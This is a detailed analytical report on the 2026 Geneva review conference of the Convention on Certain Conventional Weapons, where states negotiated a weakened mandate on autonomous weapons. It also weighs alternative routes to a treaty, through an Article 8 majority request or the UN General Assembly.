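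The informal format also made the talks harder to follow. Anyone can consult the UN's recordings and transcripts of the September preparatory meeting, but for the November drafting the public has to rely on what participants told reporters. This suited any government that wanted to weaken the text without taking responsibility for it.

Several states outside the convention could no longer attend the negotiations, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference chair in protest, which the Guardian considered a rare scene, according to Bot Mutiny. Egypt has signed the convention but never ratified it, and only parties can give or refuse consent, so it would have had no part in the decision anyway. But a state has to join the CCW before it can join one of its protocols, and a government that cannot listen to the talks has less reason to join. About a third of the UN's members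 are outside the convention, and many of them had just voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for negotiations.

The few openings for a majority decision in the CCW lie in the rules of procedure, for example in the president's power to rule on points of order. But the conference had no agreed rules, so a president who wanted to try one of them would have had little to rely on. The parties could still adopt a final document at the end of the week, but only because nobody objected.

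### Four proposals for the next mandate

The proposals differed in how long the talks should last and whether they should end in binding rules. In the most ambitious one, working paper 7 of the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Løvold counts a dozen states that supported this deadline.

A second proposal had the same aim but allowed two years, until 2028. It circulated before the conference opened and became the main basis for discussion. Most of the 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one could accept this timetable, including some that considered one year too short.

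Other governments were willing to start talks if the parties left the legal form open. Germany, for example, reportedly backed an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. Leaving the form open let a government take part without deciding in advance whether it would accept new obligations.

The United States wanted five years of talks leading to a non-binding text. Those talks would have run until about 2031, when the next review conference is due. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the plan and told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, Bot Mutiny reports. By that measure, the one-year proposal allowed slightly too little time and the two-year proposal allowed more than enough. Both comparisons assume frequent meetings and a majority that can settle disputes by voting,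 neither of which the CCW offered.

Even a mandate to negotiate a protocol would not have guaranteed one, because any party could still have refused to adopt the result. Supporters wanted the mandate because governments would have had to write the text as legal duties from the start. Delegations could not sensibly have rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, as some had done in September. A government that blocked the finished text would also have had to explain why it had agreed to negotiate it.

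### How the wording changed

The account of the closed-door drafting comes mainly from Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. Løvold also criticized the draft publicly on Friday, while delegates were still working on it. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Løvold as saying that the draft looked "designed to keep talks trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process". Other reports confirm the starting point, part of Friday's draft and the final change of verb. Nobody else has published the versions in between.

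| When | Wording under discussion | Reported objections |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028 | Russia and the United States |
| Thursday evening | The same text in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Russia and the United States, without details of who proposed what |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" | Russia, reportedly for lack of instructions to agree to any negotiations |
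| Friday night | A "protocol" | Russia and the United States, without details |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | The same |
| Later still | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The same |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Russia, to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" |
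| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | None that prevented its adoption |

By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in brackets. One alternative, a mandate to "consider and formulate", would have set the work back several years by giving the expert group much the same task as its 2023 mandate, which also used the verb "formulate".

Delegates also argued over what the new agreement should do. According to Løvold, the draft suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" (write down) existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Governments that consider existing law sufficient should have found this fairly easy to accept, since they would take on few new obligations. Russia kept objecting, which suggests that it did not want to be tied to an agreed reading of the law, or did not want treaty talks of any kind.

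The term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen on Friday afternoon. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what it meant, because the CCW is already a framework convention with separate protocols for particular weapons. It might have meant a protocol of general principles to which states could add detailed rules later. The accompanying text proposed a protocol that would "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law, strengthen its implementation and develop further rules "where appropriate".

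Reuters also saw a draft on Friday. Its wording, "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", is close to Løvold's version. But the story in The Straits Times took the draft to mean that states would not consider binding rules immediately. Any protocol to the CCW, by contrast, binds the states that join it. Reuters may have seen a later version or looked mainly at the qualified promise of new rules.

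The talks should have ended at 6 p.m. As the deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni. Russia had repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments that day. One diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched".

Løvold describes the changes that followed as major concessions by the majority. The first was hardly a concession, since a plain "protocol" was clearer than a "framework protocol" and just as binding. The important losses came later. A "presumption of a protocol" would have let supporters argue, if states later failed to agree on the legal form, that the text should become a protocol unless there was a reason against it. Without it, a government that preferred a non-binding text only had to withhold its consent to anything stronger.

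The version from about 2:00 no longer mentioned binding elements, but it kept the verb "negotiate" and the aim of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both. Its objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is odd, because the convention's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions" and Russia calls the CCW the only proper forum for this subject.

### Russia and the United States on the last night

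Løvold's headline blames both countries for the outcome, which is fair for the early part of the drafting. The United States opposed a commitment to binding rules and, Løvold writes, joined Russia in gradually weakening the text. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that also lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

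The evidence for the last hours points mainly to Russia. It is the only country that Løvold connects with an objection to a particular word. The diplomats who accused Russia of filibustering told the Guardian that American delegates had been looking for a path to a consensus statement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the failure to launch formal negotiations to Russia. Thöni, the president, said only that "some countries" had objected to "negotiate", according to an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), so Russia may not have been alone. The most likely explanation is that the commitment to a protocol was dropped because both powers opposed it and several of their allies and partners hesitated, and that Russia then had the word "negotiate" removed.

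Russia's head of delegation reportedly said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits set at home to win concessions abroad. Nobody in Geneva could check Russia's claim before morning. True or not, it gave the other parties a reason to look for a different verb instead of waiting for Russia to accept the existing one.

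Brazil, one of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan, argued on Friday that the majority should not refuse the weaker text and leave without a deal. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands" and that having no deal would be terrible for the UN. Without a new mandate, the parties would have had no body working on autonomous weapons.

### What the parties adopted

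Under the new mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. It is then to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, JURIST reports. The group will meet in 2027 from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

The 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", but for "possible measures". The group's task expanded to "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 and is now the instrument itself. For the first time, the group can draft a complete text instead of a list of what such a text might contain. It also has to address the instrument's legal form, which it was not to prejudge under the 2023 mandate.

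A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in December 2024. That mandate, however, named a convention as the goal. In Geneva the parties weakened the mandate more by replacing "protocol" with "instrument" than by replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate".

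An open-ended mandate has also led to a treaty. In December 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war without specifying that it should be binding. Opponents of binding rules changed their minds during the talks, and within a year the parties had adopted Protocol V. The precedent shows that the 2026 mandate can produce a protocol. It gives less reason to expect a strong one, because Protocol V is widely thought to be weak, and in 2002 no major power was building its future forces around the subject of the talks.

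The mandate also does not mention prohibitions or restrictions. The talks are to build on the September elements, in which France and Spain still see the two tiers of banned and regulated weapons. Thöni told AFP that the process should work out "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate instead. This reading is reasonable, but a party that disagrees can point out that the conference considered the words "prohibitions and restrictions" and removed them.

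The group will have little time. Its two sessions in 2027 give it ten working days. If the parties allow the same in 2028, it will have twenty days to turn the elements into articles, restore whatever it can of the language it lost in September, and settle the legal form. Agreeing on the elements took thirty days. The parties could adopt a result at an annual meeting, as they did with Protocol V in 2003, rather than wait for the next review conference.

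The outcome combined parts of the four proposals. The majority got its end date of 2028 but not its protocol. Governments that wanted to leave the legal form open got what they asked for. The United States got neither its five years nor a commitment to a non-binding text. Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought" therefore fits Russia better, but it is right on the point that matters most to both, since each can still prevent a binding result.

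### Where one state can still say no

Any party, including one that joined the consensus in November, can block the process at each of these steps:

1. **The start of each session.** The expert group has to adopt an agenda before it can formally begin. The parties have not settled the dispute over observers, so Russia could repeat its conditions in March 2027.
2. **The text.** The group elaborates the instrument "by consensus", so one delegation can keep out any definition, prohibition or limit.
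3. **The recommendation on legal form.** A party that does not want a protocol can refuse to let the group recommend one.
4. **The group's report.** If a party rejects the report as a whole, the parties receive no agreed text at all.
5. **The annual meetings in 2027 and 2028.** They too need an agenda before they can take formal decisions, and they set the dates and budgets for later work.
6. **The choice of legal form.** The group only makes a recommendation. The parties have to decide, by consensus, whether the instrument should be binding.
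7. **Adoption.** A party that accepted every earlier step can still object to the finished protocol.
8. **More time.** If the group has not finished by the end of 2028, it needs a new mandate or an extension.

The veto ends once the parties have adopted a protocol, since a government that refuses to join then keeps only itself out.

Supporters of a treaty can also block consensus at every step. They did not do so in September or November, because a failure would have ended the work. Their calculation could change in 2028. A weak non-binding text might be worse for them than no text, since objectors could cite it for years as proof that the CCW had dealt with the subject. Refusing it would leave the convention without any rules on autonomous weapons, but by then supporters might have somewhere else to take the draft.

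### Reactions to the result

The Swiss government, whose ambassador had chaired the talks, welcomed the mandate on Saturday. Its foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a release that Ziegler reproduces. The ministry described the future instrument as one "aimed at regulating the use" of autonomous weapons, which is more definite than the phrase the parties adopted. According to JURIST, Thöni and the ministry also pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. This is a persuasive defence of the president, since Thöni could not override an objection, but it does not show that the result is good.

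Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. ABC News reports that she mentioned UN Secretary-General António Guterres's hope for a binding deal in 2026. Guterres, who set that deadline, leaves office at the end of the year, before the 2027 talks.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. The adopted text leaves the legal form unclear and puts off the decision until 2028. The ICRC repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

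Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" with no clear route to a binding treaty. It also objected that the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, one of the two bans the ICRC proposes. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing" and told AFP that "the technology is racing ahead", according to The New Indian Express. Their complaint about speed has some merit even if the mandate succeeds. If the parties adopted a protocol at the end of 2028 and it took as long to enter into force as the protocol on blinding lasers did, it would not bind any state until the second half of 2031.

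Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, described the result as "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called it a "damp squib" that "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, the organisation Løvold works for, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Her verdict and Løvold's should therefore not count as independent.

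The parties gave the group a larger task than before and a deadline, so "empty" goes too far. Schwarz's doubt about the framework is harder to answer. A clear majority wanted a protocol, the president looked for wording until nearly five in the morning, and the sponsors gave up one demand after another, but they still did not get the word "negotiate". Meyer, who had pleaded for a compromise on Friday, told the Associated Press, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to pursue rules outside the CCW.

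## Article 8, a majority request inside the convention

Supporters of a treaty have one option within the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and no single state can block it. Stop Killer Robots suggested this in August 2026 as a fallback if the review conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate. However, it is unclear whether such a conference could adopt a protocol by vote.

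### How a request works

The United Nations text of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol "at any time". The party sends its proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who, as the convention's depositary, keeps its records and circulates formal notices about it. The Secretary-General notifies all the parties and asks whether they want a conference on the proposal. If more than half of them, and at least eighteen, say yes, the Secretary-General must call one without delay and invite every state, including those outside the convention.

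| Step | What the convention requires | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | One party | No |
| Calling the conference | The agreement of 65 of the 128 parties | No |
| The conference's rules of procedure | Nothing specified | Disputed |
| Adopting the protocol | Adoption "in the same manner as this Convention" | Disputed |
| Entry into force | The consent of twenty states, then six months | No |

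The Secretary-General has no discretion once a majority has agreed. But Article 8 sets no deadline for replies, and because a majority has to agree, not replying has the same effect as refusing. A government that prefers not to oppose the conference openly can therefore leave the letter unanswered.

It is also unclear whether the proposal must include a full draft. A sponsor that attached one could choose the text, for example the rolling text of December 2025 instead of the weaker elements of September 2026, and opponents could not delete anything from it before the conference began.

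Only a party to the convention can start the procedure. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980), Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, who chaired the working group on the main treaty, offered delegates a version in 1980 that also let the General Assembly propose a conference. The delegates left this out of the article, and the preamble merely notes that the Assembly may look into widening the convention's scope. The Assembly's request for negotiations in October 2026 is therefore not an Article 8 proposal, however many states voted for it.

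An opponent might also argue that autonomous weapons fall outside Article 8, which allows new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons" that existing protocols do not cover. Autonomy is a function engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and some mines, which Protocol II already covers, fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But the parties have discussed a possible protocol on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and a draft could exclude mines. The objection would probably cause delay but not decide the outcome.

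### Sixty-five replies

A majority of the convention's 128 parties is 65. The minimum of eighteen has no effect today, since it only raises the threshold when there are 33 parties or fewer. In the early days, when there were only twenty parties, a proposal would have needed the agreement of eighteen of them.

De Icaza had also suggested an upper limit in one of his versions from 30 September 1980, in which the majority did not need to be "of more than 40" parties. Under that limit, the 42 parties that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 could have called a conference on their own. The suggestion also supports the campaign's figure of 65, because it implies that the drafters expected the number of replies required to grow with the membership. They were therefore probably counting all the parties and not only those that answered.

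In August 2026, 66 parties were ready to negotiate, one more than the procedure requires, and by 4 September there were 70. The request would fail if six of them did not reply and no other party joined it.

Brazil's joint statement of September 2025, which Automated Decision Research quotes, declared its supporters "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". They addressed it to the other parties and later submitted it to the annual meeting. It is not yet a reply to the Secretary-General, who as depositary asks the parties whether a conference should meet on a specific proposal. Some governments were also included in the count through a statement by the African Group, and each of them would have to answer separately.

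An Article 8 conference is legally "within the CCW", but a government may have joined the statement assuming that those words meant talks under the usual consensus practice. France, one of the 70, told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. It might hesitate to sign a letter meant to get around a Russian or American objection.

On the other hand, more than 70 parties might reply. At least about 96 voted in October for a resolution calling for negotiations. In November, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though its count includes states that were only open to one. Agreeing to a conference is also a smaller commitment than supporting its result, since a government can still vote against the protocol or decline to join it. Sixty-five replies therefore look attainable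 if governments are willing to put in writing what they have said in meetings.

### "In the same manner as this Convention"

Article 8 lets the conference agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", but the conference must adopt them "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote, and the requirement can be read in two ways for a later conference.

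On the stricter reading, which Caughley favours in the Disarmament Insight post, the "manner" was consensus, so a single objection would block a protocol. The drafters wrote "majority" into the rule for calling a conference but not into the rule for adopting a protocol. The parties' practice also supports this reading, because Article 8 uses the same phrase in its paragraph on review conferences, and the 1995 review conference adopted the protocol on blinding lasers without a vote.

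The other reading is that the "manner" was the procedure by which states met at an international conference, agreed on rules for it and adopted a treaty under them. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) records that the conference adopted its own rules of procedure at its first meeting, on 10 September 1979, and the convention on 10 October 1980. The report's paragraph on the convention's adoption mentions neither a vote nor consensus. If a new conference may also adopt its own rules, it can choose ones that allow voting.

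The drafting history gives this second reading some support. A version of the phrase appeared in de Icaza's draft of 25 September 1980, about two weeks before states adopted the convention. Delegates could not yet know whether the final decision would involve a vote, so they can hardly have meant the phrase as a record of what had happened. They may still have expected consensus, but UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the events of 1980 had not fixed a voting rule for later conferences.

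A change to the draft supports the stricter side. In September 1980 the phrase covered both a protocol's adoption and its entry into force, and a reader could have taken it as a general reference to treaty formalities. The final text has a separate rule for entry into force and applies the phrase only to adoption, so the phrase must bear on how states decide to adopt a protocol.

The case for voting is stronger at an Article 8 conference than at a review conference. A review conference is a meeting of the parties, who have kept much the same rules for decades. An Article 8 conference would be a new body that includes states outside the convention, which never took part in the parties' practice as members. Voting is also the general default under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which provides that an international conference adopts a treaty by two thirds of the states present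 and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Defenders of consensus would answer that Article 8 is a special rule that displaces this default.

If the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, and 168 states voted yes or no, as they did in the First Committee in October, 112 votes would be enough. The campaign counts 130 states that have backed binding rules at some time, and those outside the CCW could vote at this conference too. Under consensus, opening the conference to all states would make a protocol harder to adopt, because about 67 more UN members could block it, including North Korea, which voted against the October resolution.

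### The first day of the conference

The dispute would begin with the rules of procedure. The 1979 conference could adopt its rules at once because a preparatory conference had already worked on them. Article 8 provides for no preparation, so the Secretary-General's staff would probably have to circulate a draft. Opponents could then challenge every line that mentioned voting.

Russia has used this kind of opening before, as in the 2024 dispute that Varella reported, but a new conference would have no existing rules to apply. Observers' status would also be unsettled again, because Article 8 allows states to participate fully but does not mention organisations such as the EU or the ICRC.

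Supporters of a treaty would then have to decide whether to put the rules to a vote over Russia's objection. If they did, the objectors might walk out and dispute everything that followed. Without a vote, the conference would have the same veto as the review conference.

Even then, the request would have achieved something, because the conference would exist to consider a protocol and no state could spend a week removing "negotiate" and "protocol" from its mandate. A state that wanted to stop the treaty would have to reject an actual text in front of the governments that had come to discuss it. That would be embarrassing, but Russia has accepted similar embarrassment several times since 2024.

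### A procedure without a known precedent

The parties are not known to have called a conference by majority request, and they certainly did not do so in the convention's first ten years, which ended in December 1993. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference*, on the first review conference, begins by quoting the paragraph under which that conference met. That paragraph applies only if no conference on amendments or new protocols met in those ten years.

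The states that wrote Article 8 expected to need it because they had run out of time to discuss fuel-air explosives, fragmentation weapons and flechettes, which are small metal darts scattered by a shell or bomb. According to the final report of 1980, many delegations thought they could return to these weapons through the convention's follow-up procedure.

Regular review conferences then took over that role. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) traces them to decisions of the earlier conferences. One of the two protocols on new weapons since 1980 came from a review conference. The other, on explosive remnants of war, came from an annual meeting, a body that Article 8 does not mention. The parties have thus applied the article's wording loosely when everyone agreed, and have never had to settle what it means when a party disagrees.

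A sponsor would therefore be testing the procedure for the first time, against states with large legal departments and every reason to contest it.

### What happens after adoption

A protocol needs the consent of twenty states to enter into force, less than a third of the number of replies needed to call the conference. For a state that consents later, the protocol takes effect six months after that state gives notice of its consent.

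The protocol would bind only states that consented to it, regardless of how they had voted. States that did not consent at first could do so later. The United States ratified the convention in March 1995 but accepted Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, only in January 2009, according to the United Nations treaty register.

A state outside the CCW could help negotiate the protocol but would have to join the convention before joining the protocol. Every new party must accept at least two protocols, and the new one would probably count as one of them, so the state would need only one other. Burundi, Monaco and South Korea each accepted only one of the three original protocols, so later protocols evidently count towards the two.

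If the conference had adopted the protocol by vote, Russia could have argued that it was not a valid part of the convention. The Secretary-General would have faced an awkward decision about whether to register it as the sixth protocol. The dispute would have mattered less to the states that had accepted the protocol, because their own consent would have bound them to it. At worst, they would have had a separate treaty with the same rules, without the advantage of keeping the subject inside the CCW.

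### Who is ready to use it

Stop Killer Robots, the route's main public advocate, gives it only qualified support. The August briefing calls Article 8 a "procedural option" and says the choice of route matters less than starting negotiations. It explains how 65 parties can trigger a conference, but not how the conference would adopt a protocol.

Before November, governments focused on winning a mandate from the review conference. The seven sponsors of the one-year plan asked the conference for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference's committee on new protocols, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Both plans needed consensus. Any one of these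 eight states could instead have sent an Article 8 proposal to the Secretary-General.

No state is known to have made an Article 8 request in the two weeks since the conference ended on 21 November. Two weeks is a short time to prepare one, so the lack of a request does not show that governments have rejected the idea. They do have reasons to hesitate. The parties have just agreed on a programme of work until 2028, and opponents would accuse any state that went to the Secretary-General now of abandoning it. A request that drew only 60 replies would also damage the claim that most parties want a treaty.

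The November mandate does not legally prevent a request, since a party may make one at any time. Supporters could prepare a draft, ask other governments privately whether they would reply, and send the proposal only once they were confident of well over 65 answers. They could also wait for the expert group to fail. By 2028 they could more easily argue that they had tried consensus first, but the armies that oppose a treaty would have had two more years to buy the weapons.

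## The General Assembly, where a vote can open and close treaty talks

If the UN General Assembly convened treaty talks itself, nobody could seriously dispute that states may vote, because the UN Charter gives every member one vote in the Assembly and sets the majorities. Voting is also routine there, whereas the CCW's parties have avoided it for more than forty years. In autumn 2025 the Assembly's First Committee adopted 63 drafts and took recorded votes on 49 of them, according to the United Nations.

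The Assembly can convene treaty negotiations, set the voting rules and adopt the resulting text, but it cannot make any state join the treaty. It used these powers for the nuclear test ban in 1996, the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and the ban on nuclear weapons in 2017, with very different results.

### From a draft resolution to a treaty in force

The process starts when one or more UN members submit a draft resolution. To open negotiations, the draft has to convene a conference, set its dates and state that its purpose is a legally binding treaty. Experienced sponsors are available. Of the seven states that asked the CCW's review conference for one year of negotiations, all but Panama had co-sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in both 2024 and 2025, according to lists by Jones, of Stop Killer Robots, and by Bruun and colleagues.

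The First Committee votes on the draft in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes about a month later. The table uses the turnout of October 2026, when 168 states voted yes or no on autonomous weapons.

| Stage | Majority needed | Votes needed out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| The First Committee approves the draft | More than half | 85 |
| The full Assembly adopts the resolution | More than half, or two thirds for an "important question" | 85 or 112 |
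| The Assembly approves the budget | Two thirds | 112 |
| The conference settles its rules of procedure | More than half, if the Assembly's rules apply | 85 |
| The conference adopts the treaty | Whatever its rules require, usually two thirds | 112 |
| The treaty enters into force | No vote, but as many ratifications as the treaty itself demands | None |

Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, only yes and no votes count towards these majorities, so abstaining does not help the opponents. More than half of the members, 97 of 193, must be present for a vote.

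"Important questions" include recommendations on keeping international peace and security. Opponents could argue that a disarmament conference belongs in this category, and sponsors could reply that convening a meeting is not a recommendation. The Assembly has opened treaty talks with less than two thirds before, launching the cybercrime negotiations in 2019 by 79 votes to 60. The dispute may not matter for autonomous weapons, because 51 of the 163 states that supported the October 2026 draft could switch to voting no and the remaining supporters would still have two thirds of the votes.

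Opponents would have a better chance of changing the draft than of defeating it. They could propose an amendment that adds "by consensus" to the paragraph on the conference. The committee votes on amendments before the draft itself, and a simple majority is enough to pass one. Members can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. A government that likes the resolution but not the conference could then vote to remove the conference and support the rest. Such requests are common. In 2025, delegations asked for 160 votes on drafts or parts of drafts.

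The conference also needs money. Before the Assembly votes on a draft that involves spending, the Secretary-General estimates the cost and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, considers the estimate. In a 1977 memorandum on the rules of the UN General Assembly, UN lawyers explained that a decision does not become a "budgetary question" just because it costs money. Opponents therefore cannot insist on a two-thirds vote for the conference because of its cost alone. The United States, which pays the largest share of the UN's regular budget, has no veto over this spending, but it can pay late or withhold money.

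The most important line in the resolution is the one that sets the conference's voting rule. According to the same memorandum, the Assembly cannot change the Charter's majorities for its own decisions, even case by case. But a conference is a separate body, and the Assembly can let it decide by majority or require consensus. If the resolution applies the Assembly's rules unless the conference agrees otherwise, delegates can vote from the start. An Article 8 conference would not have that default.

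The Assembly's rules also provide that when a delegate challenges a ruling by the president, the members vote at once, and the ruling stands unless a majority of those voting overturns it. The CCW's rules leave open how such a challenge is decided.

Adoption fixes the wording of a treaty without binding any government to it. A government takes on the full obligations only once it has ratified the treaty, usually after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty has entered into force. Until then, a government that signs the treaty promises not to defeat its purpose.

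### The nuclear test ban of 1996

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus, negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from January 1994 to August 1996. India then blocked the text's adoption. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, and it objected to a clause that made its ratification a condition for the treaty's entry into force.

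Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. The Assembly voted without first sending the text to the First Committee, which its rules allow if it so decides. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty signed on the first day.

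The vote rescued more than two years of work, but it could not remove the clause India had objected to. Under that clause, the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the 1996 negotiations. Thirty years after the vote, the treaty is still not in force because nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

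The treaty has still had some effect. Its signatories built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected each of North Korea's six announced tests. But a single state can keep the treaty from entering into force, because the negotiators wrote that power into the text before it reached the Assembly.

### The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013

The General Assembly convened the talks on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, but required them to run by consensus, as the United States had demanded in 2009 in return for its support. The first conference ended without agreement in July 2012, after the United States and others asked for more time. The Assembly convened a final conference for March 2013 and asked the conference's president to report back as soon as it ended.

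When Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on 28 March, supporters took the treaty text to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it five days later, on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The negotiators had set an ordinary threshold for entry into force, fifty ratifications, and the treaty took effect in under two years, on 24 December 2014. The test ban went through the same procedure but has not entered into force, because its final clauses set different conditions.

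The vote did not bring in the largest arms exporters. Russia and China abstained, as did India, a major importer. The United States voted yes and signed but never ratified, and in 2019 it announced that it would not join. China did join in 2020, so a government that abstains may still join later.

The Assembly adopted the treaty text unchanged, so the vote also left in place the concessions states had made while they still hoped for consensus. For example, the treaty's rules on ammunition are looser than those on complete weapons, a difference many governments had regretted during the talks.

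### The nuclear weapons ban of 2017

The Assembly opened negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons even though the nuclear powers did not want them. The First Committee approved the draft resolution on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 23 December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The resolution placed the negotiating conference under the Assembly's rules of procedure unless the delegates agreed otherwise, so no single state could block it.

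The negotiators met in New York for about four weeks, spread over two sessions between March and July 2017. Their president circulated a first draft on 22 May, and they adopted the treaty on 7 July, less than seven weeks later. The vote was 122 to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined it.

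The majority got the text it wanted, including a complete ban on possessing nuclear weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks and none has joined the treaty since. Their absence partly explains why the talks moved quickly, since no participating state had nuclear weapons to give up.

### Rescuing a text and writing one

In 1996 and 2013 a few states blocked treaty texts that negotiators had already finished, and a vote in the Assembly was enough to adopt them. Nearly every other state, including most of the powerful ones, could accept the texts. The major powers had helped to write them and had won most of their demands. All five recognised nuclear powers voted for the test ban, and the United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty.

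In 2016 there was no stalled treaty text for the Assembly to adopt, so it could only start negotiations, and states that opposed their purpose had good reason to stay away. Supporters gained control over the treaty's content, but the states whose weapons they wanted to ban did not take part.

Autonomous weapons are closer to the position of 2016, because no finished treaty exists for the Assembly to adopt. The 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 thought the rolling text was good enough to start from, but conceded that it "remains a work in progress", according to Automated Decision Research. The elements of September 2026 are weaker. They are not treaty articles and contain no clauses on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal. The United States, which wanted the texts that others were blocking in 1996 and 2013, is one of the states resisting a binding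 result on autonomous weapons.

Negotiators would still start well ahead of those who negotiated the nuclear ban in 2017, with a description of the weapons, a two-tier structure and more than two years of drafting. Stop Killer Robots argued in August 2026 that, with this much done, one year of negotiations would be enough. That seems possible under a voting rule, though the nuclear ban is a poor guide to the pace. It was fairly simple to write because it forbids a whole class of weapon, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons has to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, and the armies affected would argue over each line.

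The CCW's expert group is supposed to have drafted a complete instrument by 2028. If one or two parties then blocked it, any UN member could submit the chair's last draft to the General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban treaty. The result would be a separate treaty rather than a CCW protocol, because only the convention's own procedures can create a protocol.

It would therefore need its own final clauses, including one on wars against states outside the treaty, a matter that Article 7 of the CCW settles for its protocols. Supporters would be wise to prepare these clauses early. The test ban suggests that they should also refuse any list of states whose ratification is required for the treaty to take effect, even if such a list seems a reasonable way to keep the major powers in the talks.

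The option of taking a blocked draft to the General Assembly could change the talks in Geneva. In September 2026 supporters accepted deletions because without a report they would have had nothing. If they were ready to take a strong draft to the Assembly, they would have less reason to give up its wording, and an objector would know that its veto could not stop the text from going forward. This works only if the draft is still strong when the talks fail. If the expert group had already weakened it to satisfy Russia and the United States, the Assembly would receive a text containing their changes, and the two countries might still not vote for it.

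### What the Assembly has done about autonomous weapons

So far the Assembly has encouraged discussion and left negotiations to the CCW. Human Rights Watch said the December 2024 resolution created a new forum under UN auspices. That forum consisted of two days of informal consultations in New York, on 12 and 13 May 2025.

Bruun and colleagues describe the consultations as the first mandated UN meeting on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, and the president of the ICRC opened by calling for a binding treaty. The chair of the CCW's expert group reported on its work. Specialists then briefed delegates on legal, humanitarian, security, technical and ethical questions, with a discussion after each briefing.

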